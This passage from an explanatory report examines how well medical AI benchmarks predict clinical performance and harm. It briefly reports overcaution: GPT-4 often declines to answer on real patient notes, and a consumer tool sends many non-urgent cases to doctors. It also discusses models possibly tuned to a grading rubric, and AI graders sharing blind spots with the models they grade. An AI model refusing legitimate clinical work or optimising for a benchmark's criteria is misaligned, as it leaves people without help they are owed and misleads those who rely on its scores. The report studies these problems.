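For five of the seven models, accuracy on the records was at least 17 points higher when the model had answered the matching exam question correctly. A correct answer on MedQA therefore has some predictive value for related patients, although part of the link may exist because common diseases are easier in both settings. Even when the exam answer was correct, no model agreed with the doctors more than 56% of the time.

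MedQA scores were no help in choosing between these models. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order in both. Llama 3 was second from last on MedQA but best on the records. This result is fragile. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28% isn't a fair measure of its knowledge, and its 71% on MedQA is ten points below the 81.4% that Nori and colleagues reported for a plain prompt. But leaving GPT-4 out raises the correlation only to about 0.13.

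The matching of questions with patients is also loose. Doctors prescribe amantadine for more than one reason, and another drug would often have been just as good, so a model can give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong. Alaa and colleagues accept that there may be better ways to do the matching and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

They also checked content validity, using software to pick out the medical concepts in each text and sorting questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Real notes contain far more medical concepts than MedQA cases, and many of those concepts are irrelevant to the decision at hand. Exam writers have already removed most such details from their questions.

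### A knowledge test can be valid for knowledge

A defender of MedQA could reply that it was never meant to predict clinical performance. A written driving test can be a good test of traffic rules even if it doesn't predict who will crash. Likewise, a model that picks amantadine for the right reasons has encoded some correct information about the drug, however it performs on a long, messy hospital note.

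Alaa and colleagues argue that a model "encodes medical knowledge" only if it can also retrieve and apply that knowledge in practice. This standard seems too strict, because a model can encode a fact and still fail to use it when a note is cluttered or when its safety training makes it decline to answer. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also suggests that MedQA detects knowledge that carries over to patients.

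If MedQA measures knowledge, a low score is a good reason not to use a model in a clinic, since the model probably lacks facts it would need. A high score removes that objection, but the model may still be unable to find the relevant facts in a patient's record, order the right test or notice that information is missing.

### The correlation across 168 studies

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) used published results to look for a link between exam scores and clinical performance. They searched for studies from January 2023 to January 2025 that had tested at least three language models on a clinical task. From 19,322 papers they kept 168, which contained 702 scores for 85 models on 195 tasks. They then collected benchmark scores for the same models from papers, technical reports and developers' documentation.

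For each task, they ranked the models by clinical score and by benchmark score and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If three models rank A, B, C on MedQA and A, C, B on the clinical task, $\rho$ is 0.5. Kim and Yoon then combined the tasks, giving somewhat more weight to those with more samples.

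MedQA had the highest correlation of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.588. Its Kendall's tau was 0.520. This is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score therefore also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Even this moderate figure probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical work, because much of the "clinical" performance came from other exams. Multiple-choice questions supplied 66% of the 702 scores. The correlation was highest where the task most resembled MedQA:

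| Source of the clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist board exams | 0.76 | 19 |
| Quizzes | 0.66 | 20 |
| Patients' frequent questions | 0.58 | 8 |
| Short written cases | 0.54 | 34 |
| Other | 0.36 | 13 |

The correlation also varied by skill. It was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients, 0.48 for managing a patient's care overall and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. It varied less by answer format, at 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks that people rated.

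Each correlation is also based on very few models, an average of 3.6 per task. With three models, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. Just over half of the evaluations involved OpenAI's GPT models, so many tasks probably compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 would outscore GPT-3.5 on almost any test.

Missing data is another weakness. No published score existed for 42.4% of the combinations of model and medical benchmark, so Kim and Yoon estimated the missing scores from the ones they had. When they hid some known scores to check the method, the estimates were fairly accurate, with an average error of about two points. Still, some models' "MedQA scores" are estimates based on their results on other medical tests. The search also ended too early for the study to show much about reasoning models.

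### Do MedQA gains track general ability?

Some tests that have nothing to do with medicine predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA did:

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with clinical performance |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing-style questions | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 0.540 |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | 0.539 |
| HumanEval | Writing short computer programs | 0.524 |
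| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 0.390 |
| MMLU anatomy | Anatomy | 0.297 |

With so few models per task, MedQA's lead of 0.048 over school arithmetic may well be due to chance. MedQA scores also correlated more closely with general benchmarks (0.867 on average) than with other medical ones (0.809). This doesn't show that MedQA is more a general test than a medical one, because the medical group includes PubMedQA and MMLU anatomy, which correlate poorly with almost every other benchmark and pull the average down.

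The most likely explanation is a common cause, since newer and larger models tend to be better at arithmetic, programming and medicine all at once. PaLM's gains from size alone and Medprompt's similar benefit on mostly non-medical exams support this explanation. Most of the rise in MedQA scores since 2022 therefore probably reflects gains in general ability.

If general ability drives both exam scores and clinical performance, a higher MedQA score suggests better clinical performance when it comes from a better general model. It is much weaker evidence when a developer has raised it by training on exam questions. Kim and Yoon found some support for this when they combined all the tasks into one estimate of clinical performance per model, because models with medical fine-tuning did not do substantially better than general models of similar size.

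Those estimates are rough, though. They place Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, above the passing standard for people, but Kim and Yoon warn that the model's position is based on few comparisons.

### Hospital cases in which the model must ask

Researchers can also build tests from clinical work. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. Its dataset covers 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston hospital's emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 an inflamed gallbladder, 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis, an inflammation of the large bowel (*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025).

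The main difference from MedQA is that the model has to ask for evidence. It sees the results of the physical examination, blood tests and scans only when it requests them (*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, 2026). It can therefore fail by skipping the examination or by settling on a diagnosis before it orders a scan.

A second version of the test gives the model all the findings at once. In an example from *MedGuideX* (2026), the patient has pain and tenderness in the lower right abdomen, a high white blood cell count, and a scan showing a swollen appendix, and the model must name the most likely diagnosis, appendicitis. Someone has already made the difficult decisions about what to examine and which scan to order, so this version is close to an ordinary exam question.

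All the patients in the dataset had one of four conditions, so a model that always answered "appendicitis" would score 40%. None had harmless stomach pain, so the test can't detect a model that sends too many healthy people for scans or surgery.

The language models of 2024 are outdated, but Alaa and colleagues still cite Hager's study as evidence that irrelevant details easily distract models, and the cases remain in use. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) covers these four diseases and eight others. It examines the final answer and also the path to the diagnosis, which a MedQA score does not measure. It identified a decisive step in 179 of 740 runs on appendicitis cases, and 104 of those steps (58%) were tests that guidelines recommend. For bowel obstruction, the share was 96%.

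Errors can also accumulate when a model works through a case in steps. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that doctors make linked decisions about symptoms, tests, treatment and follow-up, while most benchmarks score each question separately. The share of cases that a model gets entirely right can be well below its accuracy on single steps, as with ReMedQA's seven versions of each question.

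One early step is the differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. MedQA questions provide part of this list by including four answer options. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study that tested 21 models on this step separately. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports failure rates above 80% for differential diagnosis but below 40% for the final diagnosis. The models did much better once they had comprehensive information, which exam questions also provide.

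### Changing one's mind: script concordance tests

A script concordance test measures how people revise a judgement when they learn something new. For example, a question might describe a man with stiff limbs and a tremor, suggest Parkinson's disease, and then add that he started an antipsychotic drug last month. The test-taker rates how this changes the likelihood of Parkinson's on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely". Antipsychotics can cause the same symptoms, so the diagnosis should become less likely, but experts may disagree about how much.

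The usual scoring allows for that disagreement. An answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten experts say "less likely", three say "much less likely" and one says "neither", these answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

There is evidence that, in people, script concordance tests measure something that grows with clinical experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave one of these tests to 155 participants. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Since even specialists fall well short of 100, a score of 70 on this kind of test is not comparable with 70% on MedQA.

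McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, which reduces the risk of leakage. They compared language models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the scores of five of the ten models:

| Model | Script concordance score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
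| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or senior physicians. Their ranking also differs from that on MedQA, where o1-preview was well ahead of GPT-4o in tests by Nori and colleagues. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, calls this reversal surprising. Training in reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because o3, which came first, is also a reasoning model.

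The reasoning models chose the extreme answers too often. Some of this may be a harmless difference in how they use the scale, since a model that answers "much less likely" where most experts answer "less likely" loses points despite getting the direction right. But PcMED Project also reports that models failed to identify when new information should make no difference. This is a more serious fault in a clinic, where most new information about a patient is irrelevant to any given diagnosis. MedQA can't detect it because its questions present all the facts together and have one keyed answer.

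### MedHELM: 121 tasks from a clinician's day

Diagnosis is only part of medical work. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121 tasks that a language model might do in health care, such as writing up a consultation, answering a patient's message, assigning billing codes and turning a research question into a database query. Twenty-nine clinicians helped draw up the list, which has five categories and 22 subcategories. The paper's 35 benchmarks cover all the subcategories, and 12 of the 13 new benchmarks use real patient records.

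| Category | Average scores of the nine models (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Support for clinical decisions | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53 to 0.63 |

The models scored higher on talking to patients than on paperwork, but the gap may reflect how the tasks were graded. A jury of three language models rated the free-text answers, while billing codes and calculations had to match a fixed answer, so a lenient jury would produce the same gap even if the models were equally good at both.

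Bedi and colleagues checked the jury against clinicians on 56 answers. Its agreement with them was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. But the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury's agreement with clinicians could be very weak or quite strong. On the 31 consultation notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less (0.31) than a simple count of overlapping words did (0.45).

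The researchers compared models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with the other models that a model wins. Reasoning models led, as they do on exams, with DeepSeek R1 winning 66% and o3-mini 64%. Two Claude models came next, then GPT-4o at 57%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last at 24%.

Average scores differed much less on MedHELM than on MedQA. GPT-4o averaged 0.73 across MedHELM's 35 benchmarks and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.71, but they are almost 16 percentage points apart on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard. MedQA ranked the two models in the right order, but a hospital relying on it would have expected a far larger difference in everyday tasks. MedQA is also one of MedHELM's benchmarks, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* now lists it as saturated.

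### A clinical task still needs a valid marking scheme

A test isn't valid just because it resembles clinical work. In 2026, a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* reported that a language model had outperformed physicians on clinical reasoning, and many people quoted its scores of 89% and 34%. According to allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, these scores come from a 22-item marking scheme that gives points for each item mentioned and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests.

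Suppose each of the 22 items is worth one point. A doctor who names only the eight most useful steps scores 36%, while a model that lists as many steps as it can might score close to 100%. In a hospital, ordering all 22 would cost money and expose the patient to needless procedures. This criticism applies only to this part of the study; another part used real emergency cases. Commenting on the study as a whole, Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist quoted by the Science Media Centre, accepted that models can make accurate diagnoses from written information but called this a small part of most doctors' work.

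### Medmarks: do the rankings match?

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 61 models and 30 public benchmarks. MedQA is now among the easier benchmarks, with an average score of 78.4%. Models average 43.9% on medical calculations, 36.8% on the trick questions that Kim and colleagues wrote to mislead language models, and 23.6% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each. Small models partly explain the low averages, but even the larger open models average only about 29% on MedXpertQA.

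Warner and colleagues divide the benchmarks into two groups. In the first, which includes MedQA, a program can check the answer. The second consists of open-ended tasks such as writing a treatment plan or replying to a patient, which other language models mark. They tested 12 models on both groups. These are the win rates of the eight that did best on the checkable tasks:

| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
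|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| GLM 4.7 | 62.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 60.3% | 51.6% |
| Baichuan M3 | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.7% | 55.1% |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between checkable and open-ended tasks is 0.55, close to the 0.588 that Kim and Yoon found for MedQA. The correlation comes mostly from the four weaker models, which do worse on both. Among the eight in the table it is about −0.14, so scores on the checkable tasks are almost no help in predicting which strong model is best at open-ended ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks first of the 12 on checkable tasks but eighth on open-ended ones.

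The choice of judges may explain part of this. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, helped mark nearly all of the open-ended tasks, and OpenAI's models take three of the top four places on them. However, the other judges included one of Google's models, and Gemini still did poorly.

The measured effect of medical training also depends on the kind of task. Baichuan M3, a medical version of Qwen3 235B, scores slightly below its base model on the checkable tasks (59.8% versus 60.3%) but clearly above it on the open-ended ones (56.8% versus 51.6%). A developer who looked only at exam-style scores would conclude that the medical training had not helped. Similarly, tuning Med-PaLM in 2022 greatly improved its written answers but left its exam scores unchanged.

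Warner and colleagues also ran an early test in which models search and update electronic patient records. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 clearly beat the 235-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model is well ahead on the checkable tasks. The smaller model solved 70 tasks that the larger one failed. In 51 of those, the larger model had used the wrong patient reference, a mistake that more medical knowledge would not have prevented.

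## What do tests of harmful advice and omissions find?

When the larger Qwen3 model used the wrong patient reference in the Medmarks test of electronic records, it failed one task. A trivial slip would have lowered its score by the same amount, even though a drug order in the wrong patient's record could kill someone in a hospital.

Accuracy counts every wrong answer alike, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on how serious the consequences are and whether anyone catches the mistake in time. A simple formula for expected harm is

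$$H = \sum_i n_i \, w_i \, (1 - c_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of errors of kind $i$, $w_i$ is a weight for their severity and $c_i$ is the chance that someone catches them. Here are two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 960 | 920 |
| Mild errors (weight 1) | 10 | 70 |
| Moderate errors (weight 8) | 10 | 5 |
| Severe errors (weight 24) | 20 | 5 |
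| Expected harm if nobody catches an error | 570 | 230 |

Model A makes half as many errors as model B but causes about two and a half times as much harm. The gap can widen if A's severe errors are omissions, because a doctor may recognise an unsuitable drug on the page but not notice that a blood test is missing. If B's severe errors are all wrong drugs and the doctor catches 60% of them, while A's are all missing tests and the doctor catches only 10%, the harm totals become 522 for A and 158 for B, a ratio of about 3.3.

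MedQA can't detect omissions, because the keyed answer is always among the options. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026. That score doesn't measure what Darwin would leave out of a written plan.

### How HealthBench scores a conversation

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models' written replies to the user's last message in 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build it, and it covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. The doctors wrote separate marking criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in total and a median of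 11 per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grading model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each one, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}.$$

Suppose someone writes that their 70-year-old mother takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and hit her head an hour ago. She has a headache, and they ask whether she can take ibuprofen. An invented set of criteria might look like this:

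| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department now | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Advises against ibuprofen with warfarin | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding in the brain | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Says that she can safely wait at home | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **15/25 = 60%** | **13/25 = 52%** |

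Reply 1 scores higher although it leaves out the one step that might save her life. HealthBench has no minimum requirement, so several smaller merits can offset a serious omission. The negative criterion doesn't lower Reply 1's score, because the reply never says that waiting is safe. If it did, the score would fall to 28%. A weighted score like this comes closer to measuring harm than plain accuracy does, but it still mainly measures quality.

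In the first results, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, xAI's Grok 3 54%, Google's Gemini 2.5 52% and GPT-4o 32%. OpenAI also reported that o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored doctors who wrote their own replies. It acknowledged that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages, so the comparison favours the models.

### Errors that the criteria miss

If Reply 1 also recommended paracetamol at ten times the safe dose, it would still score 60%, because none of the five criteria mentions paracetamol.

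In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with the real criteria. They had o3 answer HealthBench questions, then had a second model insert one error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented evidence and advice to wait when the patient needs care. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 altered answers and judged, in 80.3% of their reviews, that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

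The altered answers often got the same score as the originals, on both HealthBench and its later professional version. One altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high. The criteria worked best when they named the exact fact to check, and worst on errors that nobody could have foreseen when writing the criteria. Adding criteria for known kinds of error helped, but also led the grader to flag some of the original answers.

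This weakness lies in the test, so it affects HealthBench scores for new models as much as old ones. It could also affect training, because developers can reward a model for meeting criteria like these. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that this can make answers more complete but less factual. Med-PaLM's tuning had a somewhat similar result in 2022, sharply reducing omissions but not incorrect content.

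The wording of the criteria also causes problems. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for flaws in the professional version's criteria. The model flagged 29.6% of them for bundling several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. Splitting the bundled criteria changed scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 points but did not change the order of the six models tested, so the rankings are probably more robust than the scores.

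### A model as grader, and OpenAI as author

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of physicians and found that the two agreed about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that the comparison used 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 replies, covering 34 criteria that many conversations share. It is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

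Agreement between physicians is also a modest standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, so when graders disagreed, there was usually no majority to show who was right.

A model may also overlook the same mistakes as the model it is grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT grader may give high marks to GPT answers whose errors neither model can detect. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with o3 as the grader and reached the same conclusions. But OpenAI made both graders and GPT-5, which wrote the answers, so this test can't rule out that all three miss the same errors.

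OpenAI's role is harder to correct for. It chose the conversations, decided what counts as a good answer, and then tested its own models. The data and grading code are public, so others can repeat the scoring, but they will still be using OpenAI's idea of a good answer. OpenAI points out that its models also do well on MedHELM and Medmarks, although one of its models helped mark the open-ended tasks in Medmarks.

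### HealthBench Professional and the current models

HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 conversations with clinicians about patient care, documentation and research. Doctors wrote about a third of them while deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Scores are therefore much lower than they would be on ordinary questions. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical literature.

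OpenAI also reported that doctors had rated 99.6% of 6,924 conversations from everyday clinical work as safe and accurate, or all but about 28. Patients' own questions may be riskier, since *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to them unsafe. The two evaluations used different questions and different definitions of "safe", so the gap doesn't show that the professional product is safer.

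Independent researchers have since tested newer models. *InclusionMed* (2026) first tried the original HealthBench on eight models and dropped it because it no longer separated them well. It then ran 22 models on the professional version, eight times per question. The table shows six of them, scored from 0 to 100 on three kinds of question:

| Model | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
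|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 59.9 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 61.4 |

Models have improved since the launch. GPT-6 Astra scored above 61 on every type of clinical work in the test, from treatment planning to follow-up, so its overall score is probably well above GPT-5.4's 48.1.

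The safety scores vary far more between models than the other scores do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less than two points behind Gemini 4 Argon on clinical decisions but 30 points behind on safety and ethics. A hospital that compared only their clinical scores would miss the safety gap. There may be few safety questions, though, so a handful of conversations could account for much of the gap.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lead all three columns on HealthBench Professional, a test written by their developer, OpenAI. On the full InclusionMed index, which adds four tests from other groups, they come fourth and fifth, and Gemini 4 Argon comes first. They rank lower there partly because they do poorly on administrative work, so the drop doesn't prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI's models.

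### NOHARM: rating each action for harm

NOHARM is a benchmark from Stanford and Harvard that measures harm more directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties, from cardiology to dermatology. The researchers changed details that could identify a patient, then did the following:

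1. Language models listed many possible actions for each case, both good and bad, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 in total.
2. Three specialists rated each action on a nine-point scale, from clearly inappropriate to clearly appropriate. They also rated how much harm would follow from taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one.
3. The model wrote a plan in its own words.
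4. A grading model matched the plan to the list. Recommending an inappropriate action counted as an error of commission, and missing an appropriate one as an error of omission.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. A multiple-choice exam might have listed both plans, which would have made the safer one easier to recognise.

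The first version, from December 2025, tested 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. The expanded version, from 2026, adds ten variations of each case to make 1,100 tasks, and covers 20 general models and four clinical tools. These made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

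These are rates of potential harm, because no patient received the advice. They would apply if a doctor followed each plan exactly and did nothing else. Wu and colleagues say that their grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and it may not have been clear to a model or a doctor that these belonged in the reply. For severe harm, however, all three specialists had to agree on the rating.

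A plan to do nothing is a useful baseline. In the 2026 version, this plan, which always offered reassurance, led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. So even the weakest model was better than no advice, at least on cases difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist. The comparison depends on whether errors or cases are counted. In the first version, doing nothing produced 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, while o4-mini and GPT-4o mini each produced about 40. Yet doing nothing led to severe errors in more cases than either model did, because the models made several severe errors in the same case.

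The 2026 version combines the errors into one score, with mild, moderate and severe harm weighted 1, 8 and 24, as in the example with models A and B. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of the models, so the weights don't measure how much worse severe harm is for a patient than mild harm.

### Physicians, clinical tools and the cost of caution

Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the original cases with access to web search and medical references but not AI. On a 100-point safety score, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The average model produced a complete plan more often than the physicians did, by 15.6 points. The physicians may have written shorter plans for the same reason that physicians wrote shorter answers than Med-PaLM 2, so this gap is weaker evidence of what they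 would have done than of what they wrote down.

The clinical tools did better than the general models in the 2026 version, which agrees with the study by Feng and colleagues and contradicts the one from NYU Langone. The general models did their best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan. The clinical tools didn't need that prompt, presumably because their makers had already built in similar instructions. Some of the tools' advantage may therefore come from being set up to give the kind of answer a doctor wants.

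NOHARM penalises missing actions heavily, so a model can raise its score by recommending more. The specialists' ratings limit this, because inappropriate actions lower a plan's score and doubtful ones lower it slightly. But the ratings don't account for what the actions cost. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests might be worthwhile, but a health system can't pay for every precaution, and unnecessary tests can lead to unnecessary procedures.

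A second model can catch some of the errors. Plans improved by an average of 2.6 points more when a model from another company reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own work. The final reviewer had to be a strong model, and some combinations did worse than the best single model.

NOHARM's results cover several generations of models, including GPT-5.5. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were also tested, though this claim comes from a company whose product did well. There appear to be no published NOHARM results for GPT-6. The researchers released 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private so they could check for leakage. Two systems they built to cheat scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the tested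 models showed that pattern.

### Did safety rise with exam scores?

In the first version of NOHARM, the safety score had no significant correlation with MedQA. It did correlate with two general benchmarks, at 0.61 for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and 0.64 for LMArena (users' preferences between chatbots). The LMArena correlation accounts for about 41% of the variation in safety scores. Restraint, the tendency to avoid actions of doubtful value, was the only NOHARM measure that rose significantly with MedQA, and nothing predicted how complete a plan would be.

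Because the link with MedQA is weak, a buyer comparing current models learns little about their safety from MedQA. For example, o4-mini was the hardest to mislead of the models that Pan and colleagues attacked with altered exam questions, yet it was among the worst for severe errors on NOHARM. The weak link may be partly due to saturation, so it doesn't show that medical knowledge is irrelevant to safety.

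HealthBench results show a different pattern. The table compares OpenAI's HealthBench results with MedQA scores from Vals AI. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Model | MedQA | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o1 | 96.5% | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 96.1% | 64.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 67.2% | 46.2% |

The MedQA and HealthBench scores both rose from GPT-4o to o1. From o1 to GPT-5, the MedQA score stayed flat while the HealthBench score rose by 25 points. GPT-5 also scored higher than o1 (95.7% versus 91.5%) on a HealthBench subset limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

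So written health advice kept improving after exam scores had reached their ceiling. But OpenAI published HealthBench three months before releasing GPT-5 and may have trained the model to give the kind of answer that scores well on it. Such training could benefit users, though it would make the 25 points a poor estimate of how much safer GPT-5 is in situations the criteria don't cover.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

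One of the most dangerous omissions is failing to send someone to hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judges urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, which gave 960 replies. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race and gender and whether someone played down the symptoms.

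ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic ones such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) and approaching respiratory failure. According to DHInsights (2026), it also unnecessarily sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

Some summaries give error rates of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases. These look like the shares that ChatGPT Health got *right*, since 48% and 52% add up to 100%, as do 35% and 65%.

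The tool sometimes described the danger correctly but gave the wrong advice. In one case, its explanation mentioned the signs of early respiratory failure, but it told the patient to wait. An exam question about those signs would have missed this error, and more medical knowledge would not have fixed it.

Replies also shifted towards less urgent care when someone in the case made light of the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift. If 10% of recommendations would otherwise have shifted, this would raise the share to about 57%. Real patients often play down their symptoms, so this may matter more than the average error rate. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender. Messages directing people to crisis support appeared inconsistently in cases involving suicidal thoughts.

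The 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the clinicians chose, and would have been lower with more strokes and fewer subtle cases. The 960 replies also come from only 60 cases, each repeated 16 times, so a few difficult cases could account for many of the errors. Unlike a written case, a conversation lets the tool ask questions and the user add details. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss serious emergencies, but it can't show how often that happens to users.

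It also tested a single product in early 2026. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where the researchers work, plans to extend the tests to children, medication safety and other languages, but there seems to be no published retest with newer models. A related study by some of the same researchers tested OpenEvidence, which is meant for doctors. Its title gives the main result, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026). A tool for doctors may have reason to be more cautious than one for the public, so ChatGPT Health's failures shouldn't be taken as typical of all medical chatbots.

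### A reminder about safety

Another study led by Mount Sinai gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions, with and without a short safety reminder in the prompt. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time without the reminder and 10.1% with it. The rate fell for 19 of the 20 models.

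The reminder contained no medical knowledge, so the models must already have known enough to avoid about four in ten of the harmful choices. This resembles the effect of prompting on exam scores, but a hospital can't count on every doctor to add a reminder. Developers could build one into their products, but the remaining 10.1% would need another safeguard.

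## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models?

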